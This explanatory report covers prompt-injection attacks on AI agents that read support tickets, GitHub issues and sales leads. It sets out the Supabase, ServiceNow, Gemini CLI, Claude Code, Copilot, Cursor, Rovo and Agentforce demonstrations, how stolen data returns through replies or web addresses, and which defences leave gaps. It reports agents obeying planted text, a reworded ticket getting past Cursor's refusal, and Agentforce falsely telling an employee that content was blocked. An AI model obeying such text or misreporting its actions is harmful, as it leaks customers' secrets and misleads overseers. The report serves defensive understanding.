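- **Attaching a file.** An attachment can hold far more than a comment. The Data Center service desk interface lets a program attach files to a comment whose visibility it has to state. The MCP server's tool attaches a file to the ticket itself, and its description doesn't state who can then open it.

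The attachment tool takes a "local file", one on the computer where the AI agent's client runs. If the client lets the AI agent choose the file, the data at risk includes documents on the support engineer's computer that were never in the service desk.

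## Where else has the same loop been demonstrated?

Between mid-2025 and April 2026, security researchers demonstrated similar attacks on a support database built with Supabase, on ServiceNow, and on several bots that process bug reports and code changes on GitHub. In all but one, the stolen data came back through the same ticket, issue or code change that had carried the attacker's instructions. In the exception, an attack on GitHub's Copilot, the data came out in a new object that the AI agent created.

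### Supabase: a coding assistant reads the support tickets

Supabase is a database platform for web and mobile apps. General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated the attack on an app with a support form, and Willison (2025) quotes the main steps in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

The app saves messages from its support form, and the replies to them, in a database table called `support_messages` rather than in a separate service desk. The database also contains a private table, `integration_tokens`, which holds secret credentials. An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket that asks for the private table's contents to be posted as a new message. Later, a developer asks the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reads them through Supabase's MCP server and follows the attacker's instructions.

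According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the assistant needs only two database queries to leak the credentials. One reads every row of the private table, and the other inserts the result into the ticket's thread. The attacker then refreshes the page and finds the credentials in a new message.

The data therefore returned through the ticket that carried the instructions. Supabase doesn't dispute this. Its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), describes private data going back into a text field that the attacker could see.

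### Why the support engineer's role was safe

Pomerium, which sells software for controlling what AI agents can access, sets out the three roles in the app:

| Role | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own ticket | Their own ticket and its messages |
| Support engineer | Tickets, but no sensitive tables | Replies to tickets |
| Developer's AI assistant | Every table | Every table |

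Row-level security, a database feature that checks whether a role may read or change each row of a table, limits what the customer and the support engineer can access. The assistant connected with a `service_role` key, which skips those checks by design. Supabase's documentation warns developers never to expose such a key to customers.

A support engineer would see the same planted text when she opened the ticket. She would probably ignore it, but the credentials would be safe even if she didn't, because her database role couldn't read the private table. An AI agent that connected with her role might try to follow the instructions, but it couldn't get the credentials either.

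But her role protects only the private table. She can see and answer many customers' tickets, so an AI agent with her role could still copy one customer's address into another customer's ticket, as in the T1 and T2 example.

Another difference from that example is that support engineers can read the ticket but are not allowed to read the credentials, so they are outside A(d). Even an internal note containing the credentials would have leaked them to the support team. An internal note is safe only for data that all staff who can read the ticket are allowed to see.

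The root problem was that the assistant used an administrator's key for a support engineer's task. Listing tickets requires no access to `integration_tokens`, so a narrower key would have been enough. This fix would help less in Cato's demonstration against Atlassian, where the AI agent had only a support engineer's permissions.

General Analysis wrote that the `service_role` key bypasses row-level security. Supabase objects to the word "bypass" and says its protections remained fully enforced, though it concedes that the MCP server operated with a higher privilege in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the checks still applied to customers and support engineers, but never to the assistant's key.

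### Supabase's reply

Supabase published its reply on 16 September 2025, about ten weeks after Willison's post. It made three main points.

No Supabase customer had reported a data leak through MCP, though some coverage made the demonstration sound like a real breach. Pomerium, for example, calls it an "incident" and a "data leak". The absence of reports is limited evidence that no leak occurred, since someone has to notice a leak before reporting it. A stolen credential in a support thread is easy to miss unless a support engineer reopens the ticket.

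Second, Supabase says the problem isn't specific to MCP and comes from how language models interact with tools. That seems right, because the assistant could have run the same two queries through another interface with the same key. Supabase also says it had never offered a hosted MCP server. Its server is open-source software that developers or other companies run themselves.

Third, Supabase advises customers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live data of an app's real users. They should use a development database, a test copy or anonymised data instead. This removes the data an outsider would want to steal. However, Supabase acknowledges in its reply that many of its customers build directly on their production database and have no security team. The reply's author reacted at first by arguing with General Analysis about the set-up, then realised that people do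 work this way.

The advice is also hard to apply to support work. Developers can test a new feature with invented tickets, but they need real ones to find out what customers are complaining about today. For that use, Supabase's advice amounts to not using an AI agent with its MCP server.

A less drastic option is the server's read-only mode, which blocks every query that changes the database. Supabase's documentation already recommended it when Willison wrote his post, and he noted that it stops the attacker from getting data out in this demonstration. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the assistant can read private data and reveal it another way. The company had also tried warnings and filters, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

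### ServiceNow: one AI agent recruits another

In the Supabase demonstration, a single AI agent had all the access the attack needed. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, described an attack in which the agent that read the ticket could not carry out the instructions by itself and got help from another agent.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, targeted Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, which organisations use to automate tasks such as sorting and summarising tickets. Its agent discovery feature lets an AI agent that can't complete a task pass part of it to another agent, even if nobody has connected the two in advance. A background component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent, and another component hands over the work. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components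 exist.

Agent discovery depends on three settings, all of which were on by default:

1. **The language model supports discovery.** Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
2. **The AI agents belong to the same team.** ServiceNow automatically groups AI agents into a team when an organisation deploys them to the same chat assistant.
3. **The AI agents are discoverable.** ServiceNow marks each one as discoverable when the organisation publishes it.

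For his test, Costello deployed several AI agents that only an administrator could use. Two of them come with ServiceNow. One reads tickets to summarise and categorise them, and the other can read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As this user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. The instructions told any AI agent reading the ticket to copy the description of someone else's ticket into this one, and to find other AI agents if it couldn't do so alone. The administrator then used the first AI agent on the ticket, and that agent recruited the second. When the ordinary user looked at the ticket again, its description contained the text from the other ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

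This demonstration completed the whole loop. The AI agent wrote the data back by editing a field, so restricting agents' comments to internal notes would not have stopped it.

Unlike the attacker in Cato's test, Costello's had a user account in the organisation's ServiceNow system. Costello's test therefore applies to an employee who wants to read a colleague's ticket at least as well as it applies to a customer, and it doesn't show that someone without an account could do the same.

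### Whose permissions the AI agents used

The AI agents had the administrator's permissions because, by default, Now Assist runs an agent with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the Atlassian demonstration, but more is at stake because an administrator can usually see much more than a support engineer.

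Agent discovery gave the first AI agent access to another AI agent's tools without giving it any new permissions. That undermines the sensible precaution of giving only harmless tools to an AI agent that reads untrusted text. Someone who reviewed the summarising AI agent's tools would have found nothing dangerous. An administrator has to look at the tools of every AI agent on the team to judge what an outsider's ticket can do.

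Where the ServiceNow system could send email, Costello also got AI agents to email him data from other records. This leaks data but isn't a round trip. He got them to give an attacker's account the administrator role as well. That leaks nothing by itself, but the attacker could then log in and read the data without an AI agent.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers could exploit Now Assist's "default configurations". This is correct for agent discovery, but the three defaults alone are not enough for the attack. AppOmni says the attack works only when the AI agents' tools run without supervision, and one setting that forces them to do so is off by default. Costello told The Hacker News that organisations which don't examine their configurations are "likely already at risk". That goes further than his test, because an organisation can have discovery on and still require a person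 to approve each change.

### ServiceNow's position and the case for opt-in

ServiceNow told Costello that the AI agents had behaved as intended. It didn't change the feature, but it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The company also emailed its customers about the risks and credited Costello and AppOmni, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, an early 2026 article based on an interview with him. Agent discovery was still on by default at that time.

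Costello thinks only a human check would really fix the problem, but he concedes that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. More modestly, he proposes making communication between AI agents opt-in, so that each organisation decides whether to accept the risk.

There is a reasonable argument for ServiceNow's default. Each of its AI agents specialises in a narrow task, and much of their value comes from working together on larger ones. If this collaboration were off by default, many customers might never find the feature and would conclude that the product doesn't work well.

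Costello's argument is stronger, though, because customers can't weigh a risk they don't know about. ServiceNow groups AI agents into teams automatically, often without users noticing, and a warning in the documentation helps only the people who read it. Making the feature opt-in would at least require somebody to turn it on, but it wouldn't protect organisations that did, or help where a single AI agent already has all the necessary tools, as in the Supabase demonstration.

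ServiceNow responded differently to BodySnatcher, AppOmni's name for another flaw Costello found. It quickly fixed the flaw, which let an attacker impersonate a user by knowing only the user's email address. Atlassian's responses differed in a similar way, as it issued a fix for its Rovo assistant but stayed silent on Cato's demonstration. Companies patch flaws that let someone get past a check, but when an AI agent misuses permissions it legitimately has, they tend to call this intended behaviour and leave the precautions to customers.

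### Bots that process public issues on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and develop code. In a public project, outsiders can file an issue, such as a bug report, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Both resemble support tickets because the project's maintainers receive text from strangers and reply to it.

Two differences make them riskier. Anyone can read the comments on a public project, so R(t) is everyone, and any secret an AI agent writes there becomes public. Projects can also use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated workflows, to start an AI agent as soon as someone files an issue. The outsider then doesn't have to wait for a person to ask for a summary.

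The data at risk is usually different too. In these attacks, the outsider is after the workflow's own credentials, such as the language model's API key or a token that allows changes to the project.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes an attack on the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers. The project used a Gemini model to sort and label new issues. Its workflow inserted the title and text of each issue into the model's instructions. The AI agent could comment on and edit issues, and it had access to several credentials.

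Daelman filed an issue that looked like an ordinary complaint about a login button but also contained instructions to put two of the credentials into the issue's text. The AI agent did so, and the data came back through the same issue, again by an edit instead of a comment.

Daelman ran the test on a private copy of the project with test credentials, so no real secrets leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. The AI agent also had access to a token for Google's cloud services. Daelman writes that the same method could have leaked it, but he doesn't report trying this.

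Aikido says in its post that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable workflows, but it doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check. In one place it calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration of this kind, and in another "one of the first". Aikido sells a scanner that looks for such workflows, so it benefits if readers think the problem is widespread.

Whether a stranger can start the AI agent depends on the product and its settings. According to Daelman, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action run by default only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the project, but maintainers can turn this restriction off. With the restriction off, an attacker who could trigger Claude was "almost always" able to obtain a powerful token in Aikido's tests, though the post gives no numbers.

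### "Comment and Control"

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan described attacks on three AI agents that run on GitHub and named the technique "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers attackers use to direct malware. In these attacks, GitHub serves that role. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's post.

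Guan's first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security problems. He put instructions in a pull request's title, and the AI agent posted credentials, presented as a security finding, in a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log. Guan considers the log a stealthier way to extract them because maintainers rarely read it.

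He then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on two other products. To attack Google's Gemini CLI Action, they put instructions in an issue's title and comments, and the agent posted its API key in a comment on the issue. In both this attack and the one on Claude, the instructions went in and the stolen data came out through the same channel.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot returned the data through a new pull request instead of the original issue. The issue contained text that GitHub doesn't display but that the AI agent receives. A maintainer who saw only the harmless visible part had to assign the issue to Copilot, which then created the pull request with the credentials in a file. The data stayed on GitHub, where the attacker could download it. An alert that checked only the original issue for secrets would have missed it.

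Guan emphasises that the first two attacks need no action from the victim, because the workflows start automatically. But by default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project. An attack through a pull request therefore requires a project that has chosen to make its secrets available to these workflows, and Guan says only that such projects exist.

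All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan small rewards, but none of them removed the underlying cause:

- **Anthropic** rated the problem as critical and paid $100. It blocked one command that Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. It also stated that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
- **Google** paid $1,337. Guan told the news site SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to the AI agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.
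- **GitHub** first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, it reopened the report and paid $500, but described the problem as a known architectural limitation.

Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different instructions, but he hadn't tried to get around Anthropic's fix. He also expects the pattern to apply to AI agents outside GitHub, including those that work with Jira. Cato had demonstrated it with Jira ten months earlier.

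### Do the attacks on GitHub still work?

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on real GitHub workflows. The researchers' software creates a temporary project, files the malicious issue or pull request, lets the workflow run and then checks what the AI agent did. They ran each attack five times.

Their results suggest that planting instructions in the text of an issue or pull request has become much less effective on GitHub. They tried up to four such attacks on each of nine models. Some attacks aimed to steal credentials and others to corrupt a code review. Only gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, leaked a credential. The planted text influenced the reviews of two Gemini Flash models, but neither leaked anything. The other six, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted every attack.

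These results don't show that the problem is solved. With only five runs per attack, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 43%. The researchers also tested specific wordings, and a more persistent attacker would try others.

The platform made a large difference too. The researchers ported one of the token thefts to GitLab, another site for code, and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. With the instructions in the text of a pull request, the attack on Claude Code failed all five times on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded all five times on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives text from outsiders the same authority as the operator's instructions, but they didn't test this.

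Attackers on GitHub can also exploit the files that coding agents read as standing instructions from a project's maintainers. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request, and the workflow may load it before the agent reviews the change. This attack succeeded against seven of the nine models, including four that had resisted every attack through ordinary text.

In one version, the file contained instructions for Gemini to include a credential in its review comment, so the credential came back through the same pull request that had delivered the file. Someone who files an ordinary issue can't use this route, because an issue doesn't add files to the project. A support ticket generally doesn't either, so the results for ordinary text are the closer comparison for a service desk.

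AI agents are common in these workflows. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code Action, 2,200 the Codex Action and 1,600 the Gemini CLI Action. Far fewer are probably open to strangers, given the default restrictions on Claude and Codex that Daelman describes.

The following table compares the demonstrations. The three attacks by Guan appear separately because their exits and the companies' responses differ.

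| Target | Entrance | Who triggered the AI agent | Privilege used | Exit | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App built on Supabase | Message in a support form | A developer | Key with access to every table | New message in the same ticket | Not specific to MCP; don't connect AI agents to production data |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Ticket description | An administrator | The administrator's permissions | Description of the same ticket; email in other tests | Intended behaviour; updated documentation and emailed customers |
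| Google's Gemini CLI project | Text of an issue | The workflow, automatically | The workflow's credentials | Text of the same issue | Fixed within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | The workflow, automatically | The workflow's credentials | Comment on the same pull request; workflow log | Blocked one command and updated documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | The workflow, automatically | The workflow's credentials | Comment on the same issue | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
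| GitHub Copilot | Hidden text in an issue | A maintainer who assigned the issue | Credentials in Copilot's runtime | File in a new pull request | Known architectural limitation |

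## Does cutting off web access close the leak?

Cutting off web access doesn't close the leak, because a round trip through a support ticket doesn't need an outside server. Blocking outbound requests is still a sensible and common first response to data theft through AI agents. Many of these attacks get an agent to open a web address on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address, and a filter that allows only approved addresses stops that request.

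### What a filter can check in the T1 example

Suppose a filter lets an organisation's AI agent connect only to the service desk. The filter would still allow all three tool calls in the T1 example, because they go to the service desk, which the agent must reach to read tickets.

The data leaves the organisation only later, when the outsider opens T1 on the portal. On the network, this looks like a customer checking on a request, which is what the portal is for. If the service desk also emails the reply to the outsider, it sends that email itself, as it does for every other ticket. A stricter list of addresses would therefore not stop the leak. Waizel and colleagues got their data out of Jira this way, and the stolen credentials in the Supabase demonstration came back through the support thread.

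For the other exit, the planted text in T1 would tell the AI agent to open a page on the outsider's server, with T2's details in the web address. The page can be blank or missing, because the outsider can read the details in the server's log of requests. The filter blocks this request because the server isn't on the list of allowed sites.

### Three attacks that sent data to an outside server

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on the code editor Cursor that begins with an email to a company's support address. The email becomes a Zendesk ticket, which many companies automatically copy into Jira. When a developer asks Cursor to handle the Jira ticket, its AI agent reads the attacker's text and looks for secrets in her code. Cursor refused the first version of the ticket but followed a reworded one, found a login token and sent it out in a web address. In a second test, Cursor was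 ready to send dummy cloud credentials stored outside the project's folder. They weren't sent because the researcher had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor makes tool calls without asking.

Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025 and, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), published on 1 August. Cursor replied to the report within three days that it was "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to MCP servers with trusted content. Willison (2025) points out in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that this is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. A company whose support email ends up in Jira would have to disconnect Jira to follow the advice.

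For the same demonstration, Zenity Labs also lists a comment on the Jira ticket as a way to get the secret out, especially if Jira and Zendesk synchronise in both directions, because the comment could then travel back to whoever sent the email. Zenity doesn't report testing that last step. Snyk Labs lists only web requests as the way out in its account of the attack, so a company that relied on that account might block Cursor's web requests but leave the comment tool on.

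A year later, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed that even an agent's outbound web access can be hard to cut off. A user uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to a web address and opens it. The attack worked with web search disabled for the whole organisation, because the setting did not remove Rovo's tool for opening pages. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of instructions, but it demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file.

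PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number but, according to PromptArmor, then stopped replying. PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, and it attributes the web-search finding to PromptArmor alone because nobody else had reproduced it. It also questions the label "zero-click", because the user still has to upload the file and make a request.

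On 8 July, Atlassian did fix RovoBlast, a flaw Varonis found that let a link fill in Rovo's chat box. That attack also put data in a web address, and in one test it carried a private API key out of Confluence. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor says whether the fix affects instructions in a file, and neither reports an attack on a real organisation.

The third attack, SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, started from a public sales form. The form uses Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves each entry as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the planted instructions took effect when Salesforce's AI agent, Agentforce, later processed the lead. The agent gathered details such as company names and deal sizes and put them in a web address. A browser has to look up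 a site's name before it can open the address, and that lookup alone can carry data to the attacker.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the browser automatically loaded an image from the address, so no employee had to click on anything. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control was meant to block unapproved addresses, but it had a flaw. In a second version of the attack, the workplace chat service Slack contacted the address to build a link preview.

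Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June. Poireault dates the fix for the address control to 18 August and treats it as the end of the problem. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, says the fix was confirmed on 19 August and dates the last repair to 21 September. The flaws have no CVE number. 三村 found no confirmed exploitation in public material, and Poireault's article includes no statement from Salesforce on whether attackers used the flaws.

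The September fix addressed a different problem. Agentforce could post messages in a company's Slack without asking the user, so an outsider could use a planted lead to send phishing messages to employees. Posting there doesn't require an outside address, so the problem needed a separate fix, and Salesforce now requires the user's confirmation by default. That case involved phishing rather than stolen data, but a public reply on T1 doesn't require an outside address either, so it would need one too.

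### How the two exits compare

To steal data through a write-back, an outsider needs a ticket whose replies they can read and an AI agent that can write to it. The outbound exit requires a server that records requests and a program on the victim's side that will contact it, but the outsider never has to see the ticket again. This matters for SalesBleed because someone who fills in a sales form normally gets no page where they can follow the record, so any customer data that Agentforce only wrote into the lead would not have reached the attacker.

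Whether a defender can see an outbound request depends on which computer sends it. In the image version of SalesBleed, the request came from an employee's browser, so the company's network equipment could have logged or blocked it. In the Slack version, it came from Slack. Rovo is a hosted service, so its page requests probably come from Atlassian's servers and never cross the customer's network, which means an office firewall may miss them too.

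A write-back leaves no unfamiliar address in any log. The service desk records that a support engineer's account commented on a ticket she was working on, which is routine. But any colleague who opens T1 can see the comment.

A comment can also hold more data than a web address, since it has room for several pages of text and many web servers reject addresses longer than several thousand characters. A name lookup carries far less, because a domain name has at most 253 characters. An attacker can get around these limits by sending many requests, and none of the three reports measures how much data could leave. T2's home address and account number would fit in either a comment or a web address. The limits matter more to an attacker who wants every ticket in the queue and would need many requests, which are easier to notice when they all go to one unknown server.

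A public reply and an outbound request differ most in the evidence they leave. A public reply leaves a copy of the stolen data on the organisation's own system, so unless someone deletes or edits it, an investigator can see exactly which customer to warn. An outbound request leaves the copy in the attacker's server log. PromptArmor found that a user who reopened the chat saw Rovo's suggested ticket updates but no sign of the leak. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) warns that the steps of such an attack can look like "normal research" in the audit trail.

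The message the employee sees can even be wrong. Antipov reports that, after the data had already left, Agentforce could tell an employee that security policies had blocked the content. An investigator who believed that message would close the case.

With both exits, the planted text stays in place after the leak. In SalesBleed, the lead remained in Salesforce, and Antipov notes that every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work. Likewise, if a support engineer in T1 deleted the AI agent's reply but left the planted text in the ticket, the next summary could start the leak again.

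### Which fixes leave the other exit open

| Fix | Data placed in a web address | Public reply on T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI agent contact only approved addresses | Stops it, unless another program sends the request | No effect |
| Remove unapproved addresses from the AI agent's output | Stops leaks through links and images | No effect |
| Switch off web search | May leave a tool that opens pages | No effect |
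| Restrict the AI agent's comments to internal notes | No effect | Stops it, but the AI agent may still edit a field that the requester can read |
| Take away every tool that writes to tickets | No effect | Stops it |
| Keep T2 out of the AI agent's reach | Stops T2's data from leaving | Stops T2's data from leaving |

The second row is Salesforce's approach, which PromptArmor describes in a separate article and calls a powerful defence. Before Agentforce's answer appears in the Salesforce web app, the software substitutes a placeholder for every web address that isn't marked as trusted, so the browser has nothing to load. The reply on T1 would pass through unchanged because it contains a street address but no web address.

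Conversely, an organisation that limited its AI agent to internal notes after reading about Cato's demonstration would still be exposed if the agent could open web pages.

Willison writes that the only way he knows to avoid these attacks is to cut off one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. On a service desk, blocking web access doesn't fully cut off any of them. Varonis concludes from its own research that "blocking one exit does not eliminate the risk". It cites SearchLeak, an attack in which the AI assistant couldn't reach the internet but the data still escaped through trusted services and the user's browser.

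Varonis mainly recommends limiting which systems the assistant can read, which works however an attacker tries to get the data out. It suggests keeping legal, personnel and financial material entirely out of the assistant's reach. Administrators can do some of this in Rovo by blocking it for particular apps, but The Hacker News notes that on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as any one of those apps still has Rovo switched on.

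A support team can follow this advice for payroll files without losing much, but old tickets such as T2 are harder to give up.

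## Why are queues open to outsiders especially exposed, and has this happened outside tests?

Queues open to outsiders are especially exposed because they exist to bring text from strangers to someone with internal access. An attacker has to get into the organisation before planting instructions in an internal document, but anyone can submit text to an open support queue. As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal stealing data through a round trip, though such a theft would be easy to miss.

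### How a stranger's text reaches the AI agent

Filing a ticket is easy by design. Some organisations require an account, while others accept a web form with only a name and an email address. Waizel and colleagues found many companies' portals with an ordinary web search. Hiding a portal from search engines wouldn't help much, because customers need the address and an attacker can be a customer.

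Many service desks also turn incoming email into tickets, so anyone who knows the support address can write to the queue without using the portal. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, an email passed through Zendesk into Jira before a developer's AI agent read it. By then, the developer might not have realised that a stranger wrote it.

Support engineers can't delete a strange ticket the way most people can delete a strange email, because answering strangers is their job and many teams have deadlines for the first reply. They still have to answer long, confusing tickets, which are the ones they would most like an AI agent to summarise.

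Even an engineer who reads the planted text may not find it odd, since nearly every ticket asks for something. A request to look up earlier cases would stand out in an invoice, but an honest customer with a recurring printer fault could make the same request in a ticket.

In automated triage, an AI agent sorts or answers tickets as they arrive, so there may be no engineer to notice anything wrong. Dejan's team was building an agent of this kind. Such an agent could answer a ticket at night and include another customer's data in the reply, hours before anyone at the company sees the ticket or the reply.

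An outsider who plants text in a ticket doesn't need to know when an AI agent will run, because the text stays in the ticket. An organisation that connects its first AI agent next year will expose that agent to everything strangers have filed this year.

An outsider loses little when a ticket fails and can send another. Suppose, for illustration, that each ticket has a 2% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because wording that fails once will probably fail again, but the outsider can read each reply and adjust the next ticket. Fifty strange tickets in a week would attract attention at a small company, though perhaps not at one that receives thousands a day.

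### Which queues are most exposed?

The table ranks four kinds of queue by how easily an outsider can write to them, starting with the easiest. The ranking is a judgement based on how such queues usually work, and an organisation's settings can change any entry.

| Queue | Who can write | Who can read replies | What an AI agent there usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web form | Anyone | Whoever controls the email address on the form | Other customers' tickets and contact details |
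| Customer portal with login | Customers, or anyone who registers if sign-up is open | The requester and anyone who shares the ticket | Other customers' tickets, accounts and orders |
| Partner portal | Employees of partner companies, or someone who has taken over one of their accounts | The partner's employees on that ticket | Product plans, development tickets and joint projects |
| Internal IT desk | Employees and contractors, plus outsiders if it accepts their email | The employee who filed the ticket | Employees' tickets, access requests and details of internal systems |

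The anonymous form is the most exposed queue only if the organisation replies through it. If it doesn't, as in SalesBleed, anyone can plant text through the form, but the form can't send data back to them.

Ranking the queues by possible damage would almost reverse the order. An internal IT desk has the fewest possible attackers, but its tickets can reveal how to get into the company's systems. Its possible attackers include employees who want to see a colleague's ticket, which is close to what Costello tested on ServiceNow. Partner portals have a similar problem because staff tend to trust requests from a partner. Waizel and colleagues' hypothetical story about "Company A" depends on that trust.

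Many organisations run several of these queues on one service desk. If a single AI agent works on all of them, an outsider can use the anonymous form to ask for data from the IT desk. The agent's exposure therefore depends on its most open queue and the most sensitive data it can reach, even if no single queue looks alarming.

### A worked risk assessment

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) present a more formal way to make this kind of judgement in *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of a particular AI agent in a particular business. Their worked example is a developer who runs an online booking platform by herself and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. The agent reads and answers her customers' support email and can query the platform's live database. Of the several attackers they assess, they consider a malicious customer the most realistic.

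In the scenario, this customer wants other customers' personal details and booking records. He sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. For the theft to succeed, the agent has to follow the instructions, and the data has to get out. Van hamme and colleagues list the possible routes to each step and rate each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high.

They then combine the ratings with two rules. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so each step gets the rating of its likeliest route. Both steps have to succeed, so the attack as a whole gets the lower of the two ratings:

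likelihood of the attack = min(injection, getting the data out)

The customer's low technical ability doesn't reduce the injection rating, because writing a convincing email takes very little skill. The impact is High in every case because disclosing customers' personal data has legal consequences. Likelihood and impact together give a risk score of up to 9.

| Set-up | Injection | Getting the data out | Likelihood | Risk |
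|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients and removal of suspicious links | High | Low | Low | Moderate (3) |

A sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent runs its commands, leaves the injection step at High because it takes effect only after the model has followed the planted text. The sandbox can't keep the email from reaching the model, and neither can the developer, who set up the agent to read customer email.

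The sandbox doesn't reduce the second rating either, because it blocks only one of several ways to send data out. OpenClaw's tool for sending messages runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the data to the attacker. The developer also talks to the agent through the chat app Telegram, which automatically loads images, so the agent could leak the data by putting it in an image's web address.

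The drop to Moderate in the last row looks too optimistic for a support desk. A list of approved recipients stops the agent from emailing a stranger, but the attacker is a customer who wrote to support and expects an answer. If the agent may reply to customers, the attacker has to be on the list. The second rating then stays at High for a reply to his own email, and the risk goes back to 9. The same applies to a public reply on T1.

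Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are expert judgements on a deliberately coarse scale, and they suggest calibrating it with results from attack tests. Nobody ran the attack, and a "high" rating doesn't mean that the injection works most of the time. Even without precise numbers, their formula is useful for explaining how the overall risk can fall while the injection step stays as likely as before.

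### What is worth stealing from a service desk?

The most valuable item in a support ticket is often a password or key that a customer pasted in while asking for help. In August 2025, criminals stole support data from hundreds of companies and searched it for such credentials. The thieves did not use prompt injection, although a chatbot was involved.

The chatbot was Drift, a Salesloft product that businesses put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The attackers broke into Salesloft's systems and stole OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one program access another without a password. They used these tokens to log in to the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers, so they didn't have to trick a language model.

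*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google, describes a campaign that ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August. The researchers judge that its main purpose was to harvest credentials. The attackers exported support cases and other records, then searched them for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

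One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed account. On 17 August, the attackers exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The data included customers' contact details, subject lines and correspondence, but no attachments. Some cases also contained comments that Cloudflare's sales and support staff had written to each other.

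Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity linked to them. Cloudflare scanned for its own credentials, so the count probably misses some passwords and keys for other companies' services.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for secrets in support cases. But a customer who can't get a program to work may paste in its whole log, and the log may contain a key. Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a case as compromised.

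The security company Zscaler also lost plain-text support cases through Drift, along with contact, licensing and commercial information, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

These thefts show that criminals already value the data a round trip can reach. An AI agent would be a much slower way to copy a whole case database, but a key fits in a single reply and can open a system that the agent itself could never access. In T2, a pasted key would be worth far more to the outsider than the home address.

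Cloudflare expects the attackers to use the stolen information, including contact details, for targeted attacks on customers. Someone who knows what a customer complained about, and when, can write a convincing fake message from the support team.

### Injections found on the public web

Researchers have started to look for prompt injections outside tests, though mostly on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches by hand to exclude pages that only discuss injections, such as tutorials.

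They confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million. Two further sources, which scan internet-connected computers, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what these injections were for, and some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
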